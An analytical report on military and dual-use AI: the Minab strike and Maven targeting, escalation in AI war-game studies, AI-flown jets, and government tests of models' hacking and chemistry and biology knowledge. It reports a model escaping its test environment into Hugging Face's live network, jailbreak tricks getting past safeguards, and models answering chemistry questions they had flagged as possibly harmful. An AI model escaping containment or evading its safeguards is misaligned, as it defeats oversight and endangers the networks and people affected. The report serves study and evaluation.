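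There is less evidence that officers ignored warnings. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly skipped those checks for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder also reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

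The most disputed question is how far AI was to blame. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review who listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). In March, however, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign had told Albergotti that human error was to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026).

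These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a database lists a school as a naval building, software or a person relying on it may recommend bombing the school. People were responsible for keeping the record up to date, but AI could still have made things worse if officers trusted its recommendation and skipped a check they would otherwise have made. To settle this, investigators would need to find out who looked at the site, what was on their screens and whether anyone opened a recent photograph.

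Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. No public evidence links Claude to this target. Amodei's answer suggests that a company can supply a model to a classified network and know little about how the military uses it.

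The Pentagon had still not published its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the strike. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed further examination, according to Egypt Independent. Members of Congress demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Central Command has meanwhile tightened its procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

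Legal responsibility doesn't depend on whether the mistake began with a person or a program. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### When approval becomes a formality

People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when they have information that contradicts it, and to overlook problems the computer has not flagged. This is called automation bias. It gets worse when people are busy and the software is usually right. An analyst who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong will probably look less carefully at the next one.

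By a rough calculation, people might have less than half an hour to review each target. If N reviewers each work for T minutes and have to approve K targets, they can spend N × T / K minutes of one person's time on each target. The number of people who reviewed targets in Iran is not public, so this estimate uses the 20 people in the Scarlet Dragon cell. If all 20 worked for 24 hours straight, they would have 28,800 minutes for 1,000 targets, or about 29 minutes per target. In 12-hour shifts, with ten people on duty at a time, this falls to about 14 minutes. If two people have to check every target separately, each has about seven minutes per target.

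The Army has wanted to go much faster. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the Georgetown study described the "ultimate goal" as helping a commander make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A staff of 20 would have 72 seconds for each decision, compared with two hours for a staff of 2,000. Seventy-two seconds is long enough to read a summary and look at a picture, but probably not to notice that the picture is old, find a newer one and ask somebody who knows the area.

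Staff can prepare fixed targets such as bases long before a war, while a mobile launcher may be gone in minutes. The school in Minab was a fixed site, so nobody needed to check it within 29 minutes on the morning of the attack. If the reports of ignored alerts are right, the time pressure came earlier, when officials were building the target list and chose not to repeat old checks.

Faster targeting also produces more mistakes if the share of bad recommendations stays the same. Suppose 2% of 1,000 recommendations, or 20, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes will approve two bad strikes, while reviewers who catch only half will approve ten, even though a human approves every strike in both cases. Adding a second reviewer helps less if both rely on the same outdated record.

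Foreign Policy In Focus argues that a person who sees only the final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgement. That seems right, although it's unclear how many American reviewers work under such conditions. A reviewer's approval is, by itself, very little evidence of how carefully they checked a recommendation. An army could measure this by slipping known mistakes into its reviewers' queue and counting how many they reject.

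### Could AI protect civilians?

Supporters of these systems argue that better information can save civilians as well as speed up strikes. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations in Afghanistan, recalled that in 2015 planners of air strikes on the Islamic State in Syria could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target, partly because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. If software could quickly provide good evidence about whether civilians would be harmed, commanders might be able to decide sooner without guessing.

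Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The search always includes the military's No Strike List of protected sites, and commanders choose the radius and any other data to include. Since the list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid workers. AI can also detect civilians in recent images. A person would struggle to review all this information during a fast campaign.

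Minab is a fairly good argument for such a tool, since a comparison with an ordinary online map might have flagged the school. But if the reports are right, the Pentagon's software already had alerts, and officials skipped them. A new warning will only help if somebody has to deal with it before the strike can go ahead. That job might fall to the office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dramatically scaled it back, according to Michigan Public (2026).

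The magazine describes a demonstration and gives no figures on lives saved. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. He also argued that AI will speed up existing errors if it merely copies how the military works now.

US forces began using Maven's image models in Somalia in December 2017. In the two years before that, the monitoring group Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the following two years it documented 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's investigation.

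Most of that rise came from the increase in strikes. Deaths per strike went up by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to just over one in five, but the earlier share represents only nine of 64 strikes, so the difference could be chance. Trump had also designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, though they don't show that it made them more dangerous either.

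The rules that commanders set may matter more than the software. A Washington Post investigation of the war in Gaza, cited by Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, found that Israeli forces used AI to generate new targets after they had exhausted a list compiled over years. They also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept for each senior Hamas member from one to 15. More accurate information about who is in a building will not save those people if the rules allow the strike anyway. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decisions and follow the law.

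### Language models in simulated crises

If officers ask a language model for possible courses of action, it matters whether the model tends to suggest dangerous ones. Researchers have tested this by having models play national leaders in a crisis.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each game, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiating to launching a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some games began with an invasion, some with a cyberattack and some with no crisis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and often built up their arms. A few games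 ended in nuclear attacks, and the version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent.

Newer models were no more peaceful in a 2026 experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever gave in, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when there was a deadline.

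The choice of model also affects the advice. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios and asked them to choose a response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended less escalation than Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and a small Llama model. The recommendations also varied with the country the model was advising. An officer who asks about only one country would not notice this variation.

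These results don't reliably predict what models would do in a real crisis. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat it as a story or a game in which nuclear weapons are there to be used. The researchers choose the available actions, the scoring and the deadlines, and 21 games among three models is a small sample. People also behave recklessly in war games, so the models' choices need to be compared with people's. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts and several language models played through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on many individual actions. The models' choices also barely changed when the researchers described the human players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

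None of these experiments closely resembles Maven, where a model advises an officer who can ignore it. A more useful experiment would give real officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and measure how often they take a bad suggestion when they have only a minute to decide.

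## AI in aircraft, maintenance and equipment design

Unlike Maven, whose advice an officer can ignore, software that flies a fighter jet has to adjust the controls many times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each change. The US military has tested such software in simulators and then in a modified F-16. It also uses AI for slower work, such as predicting when an engine part will fail.

### Learning to dogfight

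Engineers can train an AI pilot by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to get a high score. In a simulated dogfight, the model receives the position, speed and heading of both aircraft and outputs movements of the stick and throttle. The engineers might award points while the opponent is in front of the model's guns, and deduct points for flying in front of the opponent's guns or hitting the ground. At first the model's moves are random. After each batch of fights, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make moves more likely if they earned more points than expected.

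A good move may only pay off several seconds later, as when a turn gives up a small advantage to set up a shot, so the algorithm also counts future points, at a discount. If r₀ is the score now, r₁ the score at the next step and so on, the model learns to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly less than 1. With ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, a point ten seconds away is worth 0.99^100, or about 37% of a point now. The model learns only what the score rewards, so it may not learn to avoid near-collisions if the engineers forget to penalise them.

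DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-term research, ran a contest between AI pilots called the AlphaDogfight Trials. DARPA (2020) reported that in the August 2020 final, an agent from the company Heron Systems beat a human F-16 pilot in five straight simulated dogfights. Both sides could use only their guns.

Heron's agent had a large advantage because the simulator gave it perfect information about both aircraft. A real pilot has to find the opponent by eye or with sensors, and can lose track of it. Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the agent's aim "superhuman" but warned that the simulation was far from real F-16 combat training, according to Aviation Today (2020).

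### An AI pilot in a real F-16

The X-62A is an F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that machine-learning agents first flew it in December 2022 and that it had made 21 test flights by September 2023. That September it fought its first dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of the other jet at 1,200 mph, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. Two pilots stayed in the X-62A's cockpit for safety.

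Officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how often the AI won. The programme manager said the flights were meant to show that engineers could safely test AI agents in air combat. They are good evidence that an AI pilot can manoeuvre close to another jet without crashing, but they don't show whether it can outfight a person.

No simulator copies an aircraft perfectly, and an agent trained in one may learn tricks that work only because of the simulator's errors. An official working with the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the agents after training to check the difference between simulation and flight. The X-62A has a safety trip system that takes control away from the experimental software if something goes wrong. This lets engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours.

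In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested AI agents without the perfect information that had helped Heron's agent. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that the agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards other aircraft, and made 27 intercepts over eight flights. Such a sensor detects heat, which shows a target's direction but doesn't directly measure its distance. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, doesn't mention how many attempts failed or whether the targets tried to escape. An intercept is also easier than a dogfight, because the AI only has to reach the target, not outmanoeuvre it.

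### Uncrewed fighters in late 2026

The U.S. Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly beside its crewed fighters. They would carry extra missiles and fly where commanders would rather not send a pilot. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two models into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. It also awarded contracts for the software that will fly their missions, according to D'Urso's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026).

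In October an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury drone in flight by giving it high-level directives, according to *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). This division of labour is necessary because a pilot can't fly one fighter and steer another by hand. Even giving directives may be too much work. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) links to an Air Force general's warning that pilots risk drowning in data.

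Both jets have also fired a real AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The Fury launched one from under its wing in July, and the Vengeance launched one from an internal bay in November. Missiles carried under the wings make an aircraft easier to detect on radar. However, the Vengeance fired at a target that existed only in software, according to D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). The test therefore showed that the jet could release the missile safely, but did not show that the jet and missile could shoot down an evading aircraft. Turkey's Kizilelma drone has shot down a real aerial target, as Rogoway (2026) notes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*.

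On December 3, two of each model were on their way to Emerald Flag in Florida, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. They flew the roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada without refuelling. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who helps run the Air Force unit preparing the jets for service, called the exercise a first dip of the toe. The Air Force wants at least 500 of the jets by 2032 and expects to field the first towards the end of the decade.

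So far, these jets have flown with crewed fighters, followed a pilot's instructions and launched a missile. None of this required them to choose targets. If a person always chooses the targets, the jets will be semi-autonomous weapons under the US definition, even if an AI does all the flying.

### Predicting which parts will fail

The Pentagon spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems. *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, uses a tyre to explain the maintenance options. A crew can wait until the tyre bursts, replace it every 30,000 miles whatever its condition, or use predictive maintenance, which estimates when the tyre will wear out from sensors and past records.

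Sensors might record an aircraft fuel pump's vibration, temperature and pressure, while repair records show when earlier pumps failed. Engineers match the sensor data to the repair records and train a model to find patterns that tend to come before a failure, such as vibration that rises over several flights. The model then estimates each pump's chance of failing within, say, the next month. Simple statistics are sometimes enough, and GAO notes that predictive maintenance doesn't always need AI. The repair records can be misleading because when a crew replaces a pump before it fails, nobody finds out how long it would have lasted.

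Crews have to decide how high the estimated risk must be before they replace a part. Suppose an air force has 1,000 pumps, 20 of which will fail this month, and each failure in service leads to three lost flights. The table compares a cautious threshold with a strict one.

| | Strict: replace only at high risk | Cautious: replace at moderate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps replaced early | 15 | 80 |
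| Of those, pumps about to fail | 10 | 18 |
| Good pumps wasted | 5 | 62 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 2 |
| Flights lost | 30 | 6 |

The cautious threshold saves 24 flights but wastes 57 more good pumps, or about 2.4 per flight saved. If a pump costs $10,000, each saved flight costs about $24,000, which might be worth paying in wartime but not in a routine training month. The cautious threshold also requires 82 new pumps instead of 25, counting replacements for the ones that failed, so an air force with only 50 couldn't use it.

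The example also shows why one accuracy figure is not enough. A model that always predicted "no failure" would be right about 98% of the pumps but useless, because it would miss every failure. GAO cites an airline's claim that more than 95% of its maintenance alerts are valid. That means few of those alerts are false alarms, but the airline could still be missing most failures.

The Pentagon adopted a predictive maintenance policy in 2002, yet GAO found 20 years later that the armed forces still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Army and Navy officials gave examples of forecasts that might have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 jets, but acknowledged that these examples came from limited experience. The services generally had no way to measure results.

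GAO made 16 recommendations, and by January 2026 the services had carried out nine, mostly by putting someone in charge and writing plans. Six of the seven still open concerned measuring results. The Navy now has metrics and a dashboard for its ships and aircraft, while the Army did not expect its first formal programmes until fiscal year 2027. In August 2026, Air Force officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that most of their AI maintenance work had not got much beyond experiments.

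Predicting that a part will fail is of limited use to a squadron that can't get a replacement for months. Diana Maurer, who leads GAO's work on the subject, said in May 2026 that the services were short of parts and trained staff, according to Luckenbaugh's *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*. Military Times (2026) reported that only one in four F-35s is fully mission capable, partly because of spare parts shortages. The Cipher Brief noted that overworked crews are also reluctant to repair something that isn't broken yet.

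### Designing and building equipment

Engineers simulate a new wing before they build it, and a detailed simulation can take hours. AI can speed up the search for a good shape by estimating the simulation's results. Suppose each simulation takes ten hours. Engineers could simulate 200 shapes, train a model on the results, and use it to estimate the performance of 100,000 more in minutes. They would then run the full simulation on only the best 20. This would take about 2,200 hours of computing, compared with about a million to simulate every shape.

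That comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because nobody would have simulated 100,000 shapes. An experienced designer might have tried 30, which would have taken 300 hours. The AI may well have found a better wing, but it took longer. A contractor's claim that AI cut design time by 90% therefore means little unless we know what the engineers would otherwise have done.

Claims of faster production need the same scrutiny. The Air Force repaired a damaged C-17 transport aircraft with a nose panel that robotic equipment had formed from sheet metal, according to DefenseScoop. It was the first such part to fly on an Air Force aircraft. The repair shows that the method can make a usable part, but not that it saved time or that AI was responsible for the result.

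The X-62A offers better evidence of a fast development cycle. During the dogfight tests, engineers updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. They changed more than 100,000 lines of code over the 21 flights. For the April 2026 tests, they finished all ground testing within three months, which Kohler presents as proof that the aircraft suits rapid experimentation. But much of the speed comes from the safety trip system and the two pilots on board, which make it less dangerous to fly unfinished software. Kohler gives no figure for how long similar tests used to take.

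### Jamming unfamiliar radars

In electronic warfare, each side tries to detect, jam or deceive the other's radars and radios. An aircraft's receiver measures the frequency and length of incoming radar pulses and the gaps between them, then compares these measurements with a library of known radars. If they match one, the aircraft can use a jamming method that specialists have prepared for that radar. But modern radars can change their pulses through software, so a new pattern may match nothing in the library. Specialists can record the pattern and update the library after the aircraft lands, but the crew has no prepared jamming method to use during the flight.

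During a flight, a model trained on signals from many radars can estimate what an enemy radar is doing. The pulses might resemble those of a radar that has stopped searching the sky and is tracking one aircraft, which often means a missile could follow. Another model can then choose a jamming method and check how the radar responds. If the radar goes back to searching, the jamming probably worked. This is trial and error again, but with very few trials, and the score is unreliable because the crew can't see the enemy's screen.

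A basic classifier trained on 50 radars will label a 51st as one of the 50, so engineers need to add an "unknown" category and decide how poor a match must be for a signal to go there. Armies can also save some radar settings for wartime, which keeps them out of training data. Outsiders have little chance of checking how well the models work, because an enemy who learned which signals confused a jammer would use them.

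### Why AI pilots are hard to test

Even a perfect test record can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose the X-62A's 27 intercepts were its only attempts, so it never failed. An AI pilot that fails 10% of the time would still have about a 6% chance (0.9^27) of succeeding 27 times in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

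The 27 intercepts also took place on only eight flights, so they were not fully independent. In combat, smoke, damage, jamming or an unfamiliar enemy aircraft could produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and a neural network will still output a control movement. The enemy will also look for situations that the AI handles badly. And a new version of the software may fail where the old one succeeded.

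Testers can run millions of fights in a simulator, but more runs won't reveal an error in the simulator. They can also limit the AI with simple rules. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested software meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. A rule can keep a jet above a minimum altitude fairly reliably, but it is much harder to write one that detects a bad tactic or a mistaken target.

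### Which of these uses need a frontier model

AI can fly a jet, predict when a pump will fail or identify a radar without using a frontier model. These systems need flight simulators, repair records or recordings of enemy radars, which armed forces and their suppliers often don't share. Heron Systems' AI pilot won DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, before today's frontier models existed. A jet, like a small drone, also needs software that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.

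Frontier models can still help the people who build these systems by writing flight software, drafting simulation code and extracting failure dates from mechanics' free-text notes. A government that tests the newest frontier model may therefore learn how quickly a rival's engineers could improve their AI pilot, but it will learn little about how well that pilot fights.

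## How general-purpose models are tested for hacking and weapons knowledge

Training a general-purpose model to work longer and more reliably on ordinary software also makes it better at hacking, whether or not the company intends it, because repairing code and breaking into computers both start with finding flaws. Chemistry has a similar problem, because advice that helps a student work out why an experiment failed can also help someone trying to make a poison.

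The hacking ability of these models has grown very quickly. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. By December, AISI had reported that two commercial models took over a carefully secured company network without human help.

### From a threat to a score

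Testers begin a capability evaluation by choosing a threat. They need a different test for a criminal who has broken into one office computer and wants to control the whole company than for a chemistry graduate who wants to make a weapon.

The testers then write tasks that stand in for the threat. The simplest hacking tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which testers hide a piece of text in a deliberately flawed system and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve it. These are easy to mark, because the model either produces the text or doesn't. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

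Each challenge tests one skill, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps on many computers. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

Testers give the model a command line and some hacking tools through a program called a harness, which runs the model's commands and sends back the results. They also limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model can read and write. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for its easier challenges, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for the ranges. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100 million limit, so its score depends partly on where AISI set that limit.

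Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure everything it can do, and leave them on to see how much of that a customer could get. In its own tests with safeguards on, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests that used tricks to get around its rules, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made eight attempts would have a 51% chance of at least one success. In practice, OpenAI watches for suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them, so later attempts may be harder, though someone who stole the model's weights would avoid this monitoring.

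A model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task and report how often it succeeds. They may also count how many steps it completes, or compare it with human experts. The human figure is often rough. For example, AISI estimated that its first corporate range would take a person 20 hours.

### Mythos Preview and the small network

That range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

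A long chain of steps can make progress look sudden. Suppose a model has the same chance q of completing each step and stops at its first failure, so its chance of finishing all 32 is q^32. It finishes about 3% of the time if q is 90%, 30% of the time if q is 96.3%, and 60% of the time if q is 98.4%. A model can therefore go from almost never finishing to usually finishing while its reliability at each step improves by less than ten percentage points. At 96.3% per step, this calculation gives an average of 18 completed steps, fairly close to the 22 that AISI recorded.

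Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so AISI learned little about the model's ability to attack industrial machinery.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI concluded that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. The Cooling Tower result is the better evidence for this, because the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck with only ten attempts each. Either way, a government that tests a model only once may soon have an outdated estimate of its capabilities.

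Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. These results are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but they are not reassuring, because they mean two companies had models that could take over a small network.

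The network was an easy target, however, because it had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and planned harder test networks to find out.

### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results from its hardest range so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards.

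The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate systems of user accounts, one each for the company's offices, network managers and researchers. Administrators had to use a dedicated computer, and each machine ran software that looked for and blocked suspicious activity.

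Each model started with a computer that could reach the network but no account on the company's systems. AISI told it to steal the scrambled form of a password belonging to the chief administrator of the research computers, and gave it no hints.

The builders of The Last Ones planted a route through it, so they knew the model could win, but nobody had done this for Zero Energy. To get in, the models had to form theories about how the protected services worked, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. This looks more like security research than following a manual, and AISI had never seen it on its earlier ranges.

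*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the five hours in the headline is presumably the fastest run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models cost $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mostly because it finished sooner. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs.

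AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). These results came only eight months after Mythos Preview succeeded three times on a weakly defended network.

### What this means for real networks

A mistake in the router's settings gave the models an advantage AISI did not intend. They could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected servers without first breaking into the computers that face the outside world. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have got through the company's outer defences. It is closer to an attack by someone who has already got in another way, for example through an infected laptop.

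The network also had no security team to investigate alerts or disconnect a computer, although its protective software could block a program automatically. This matters a great deal because the median attack takes more than 15 hours. A team that noticed something odd in the second hour might have stopped the attack, and an attacker who had to avoid notice would probably have worked more slowly. However, a small company may also have nobody on duty at night.

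Other differences made Zero Energy easier than some real networks. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Real networks can be easier targets in other ways. They contain old, forgotten machines and users who fall for fake emails, and Zero Energy had neither. Most organisations also rely on cloud services, which were absent from the range and could help attackers or defenders. AISI adds that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

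Careful configuration and automatic protection probably no longer keep such a model out once it can reach the internal servers. It is still unclear whether it could beat an alert security team. AISI could test that by putting human defenders on the same network and measuring how often they stop the attack and how long they take.

There is already some evidence from outside the simulations. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more sophisticated. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and entered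 Hugging Face's live network. These incidents show that some real networks are vulnerable, but not how many attempts fail.

The NCSC responded to AISI's announcement the same day with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), without waiting for a test with defenders. It has told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

### Who gains first from faster bug-finding

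Developers can't remove a model's ability to exploit flaws without making it less useful for fixing them, because defenders often have to show that an attack works before they can confirm that a flaw is serious.

Defenders benefit first if they get the model before attackers do. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. A software maker has a clear advantage if it finds and fixes a flaw before any attacker knows about it. But it has to publish the fix, and attackers can then compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. This puts anyone who hasn't installed the update in more danger than before.

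Suppose software makers publish 100 important fixes a month and a hospital takes 30 days to install each one. At any time, the hospital has about 100 flaws that attackers can read about. If AI raises the number of fixes to 1,000 a month and the hospital works no faster, it will have about 1,000 such flaws. To get back to 100, it would have to install each fix within three days. The software is getting safer because it has fewer undiscovered flaws, but the hospital is more exposed until its staff catch up.

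The number of software fixes is growing. In November, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than 1,000 fixes in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, although Horne expected one.

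Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. This seems plausible. A criminal who uses an AI agent to attack someone else's network loses little if it crashes a server, while a hospital that gives an agent control of its own network could lose access to its patient records for a day.

Three weeks after Horne's speech, the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting long-known weaknesses. They were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open-weight models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC thinks this makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gives a typical attacker no new ability. So far, attackers have gained mainly from organisations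 that neglected basic security, and there is little sign of criminals doing the kind of original research that the models did on Zero Energy.

### Chemical and biological knowledge

Testers can measure hacking ability directly by letting a model try to break into a fake network. Because they can't let anyone make a real weapon, they test weapons knowledge indirectly, either by asking models difficult questions or by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with a model's help than without it.

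Biology gets particular attention because biological weapons need less specialised equipment than nuclear weapons do. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that people with modest resources can buy the equipment and materials for biological work. If equipment is not the main obstacle, knowledge and skill matter more, and a model might supply some of both.

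The company Scale AI worked with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, on a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. Its 600 questions cover ordinary laboratory work that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50% correct, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and 48% with a model's help.

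That is a large improvement, but graduates with a model's help still did no better than the average model working alone. They may have added little of their own, or failed to recognise when the model was right. The questions are about general laboratory work, so it is also unclear how much the improvement would help someone make a weapon. Scale sells AI testing and hopes to build more benchmarks for the government, so it benefits if officials find this one useful.

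DualChem also measured whether models refuse risky questions. The models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. This is not always a mistake, since most people who ask how to purify a compound have a good reason. More worryingly, refusal rates varied little with the risk. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they didn't, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

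Two trials of uplift in biology had very different results. In the first, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, gave novices biology tasks that they could do on a computer. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This ratio doesn't show how accurate either group was, since a rise from 5% to 21% and a rise from 20% to 83% would both give about the same figure. But the novices with language models also beat experts on three of four benchmarks, so they had clearly learned, or at least copied, something useful.

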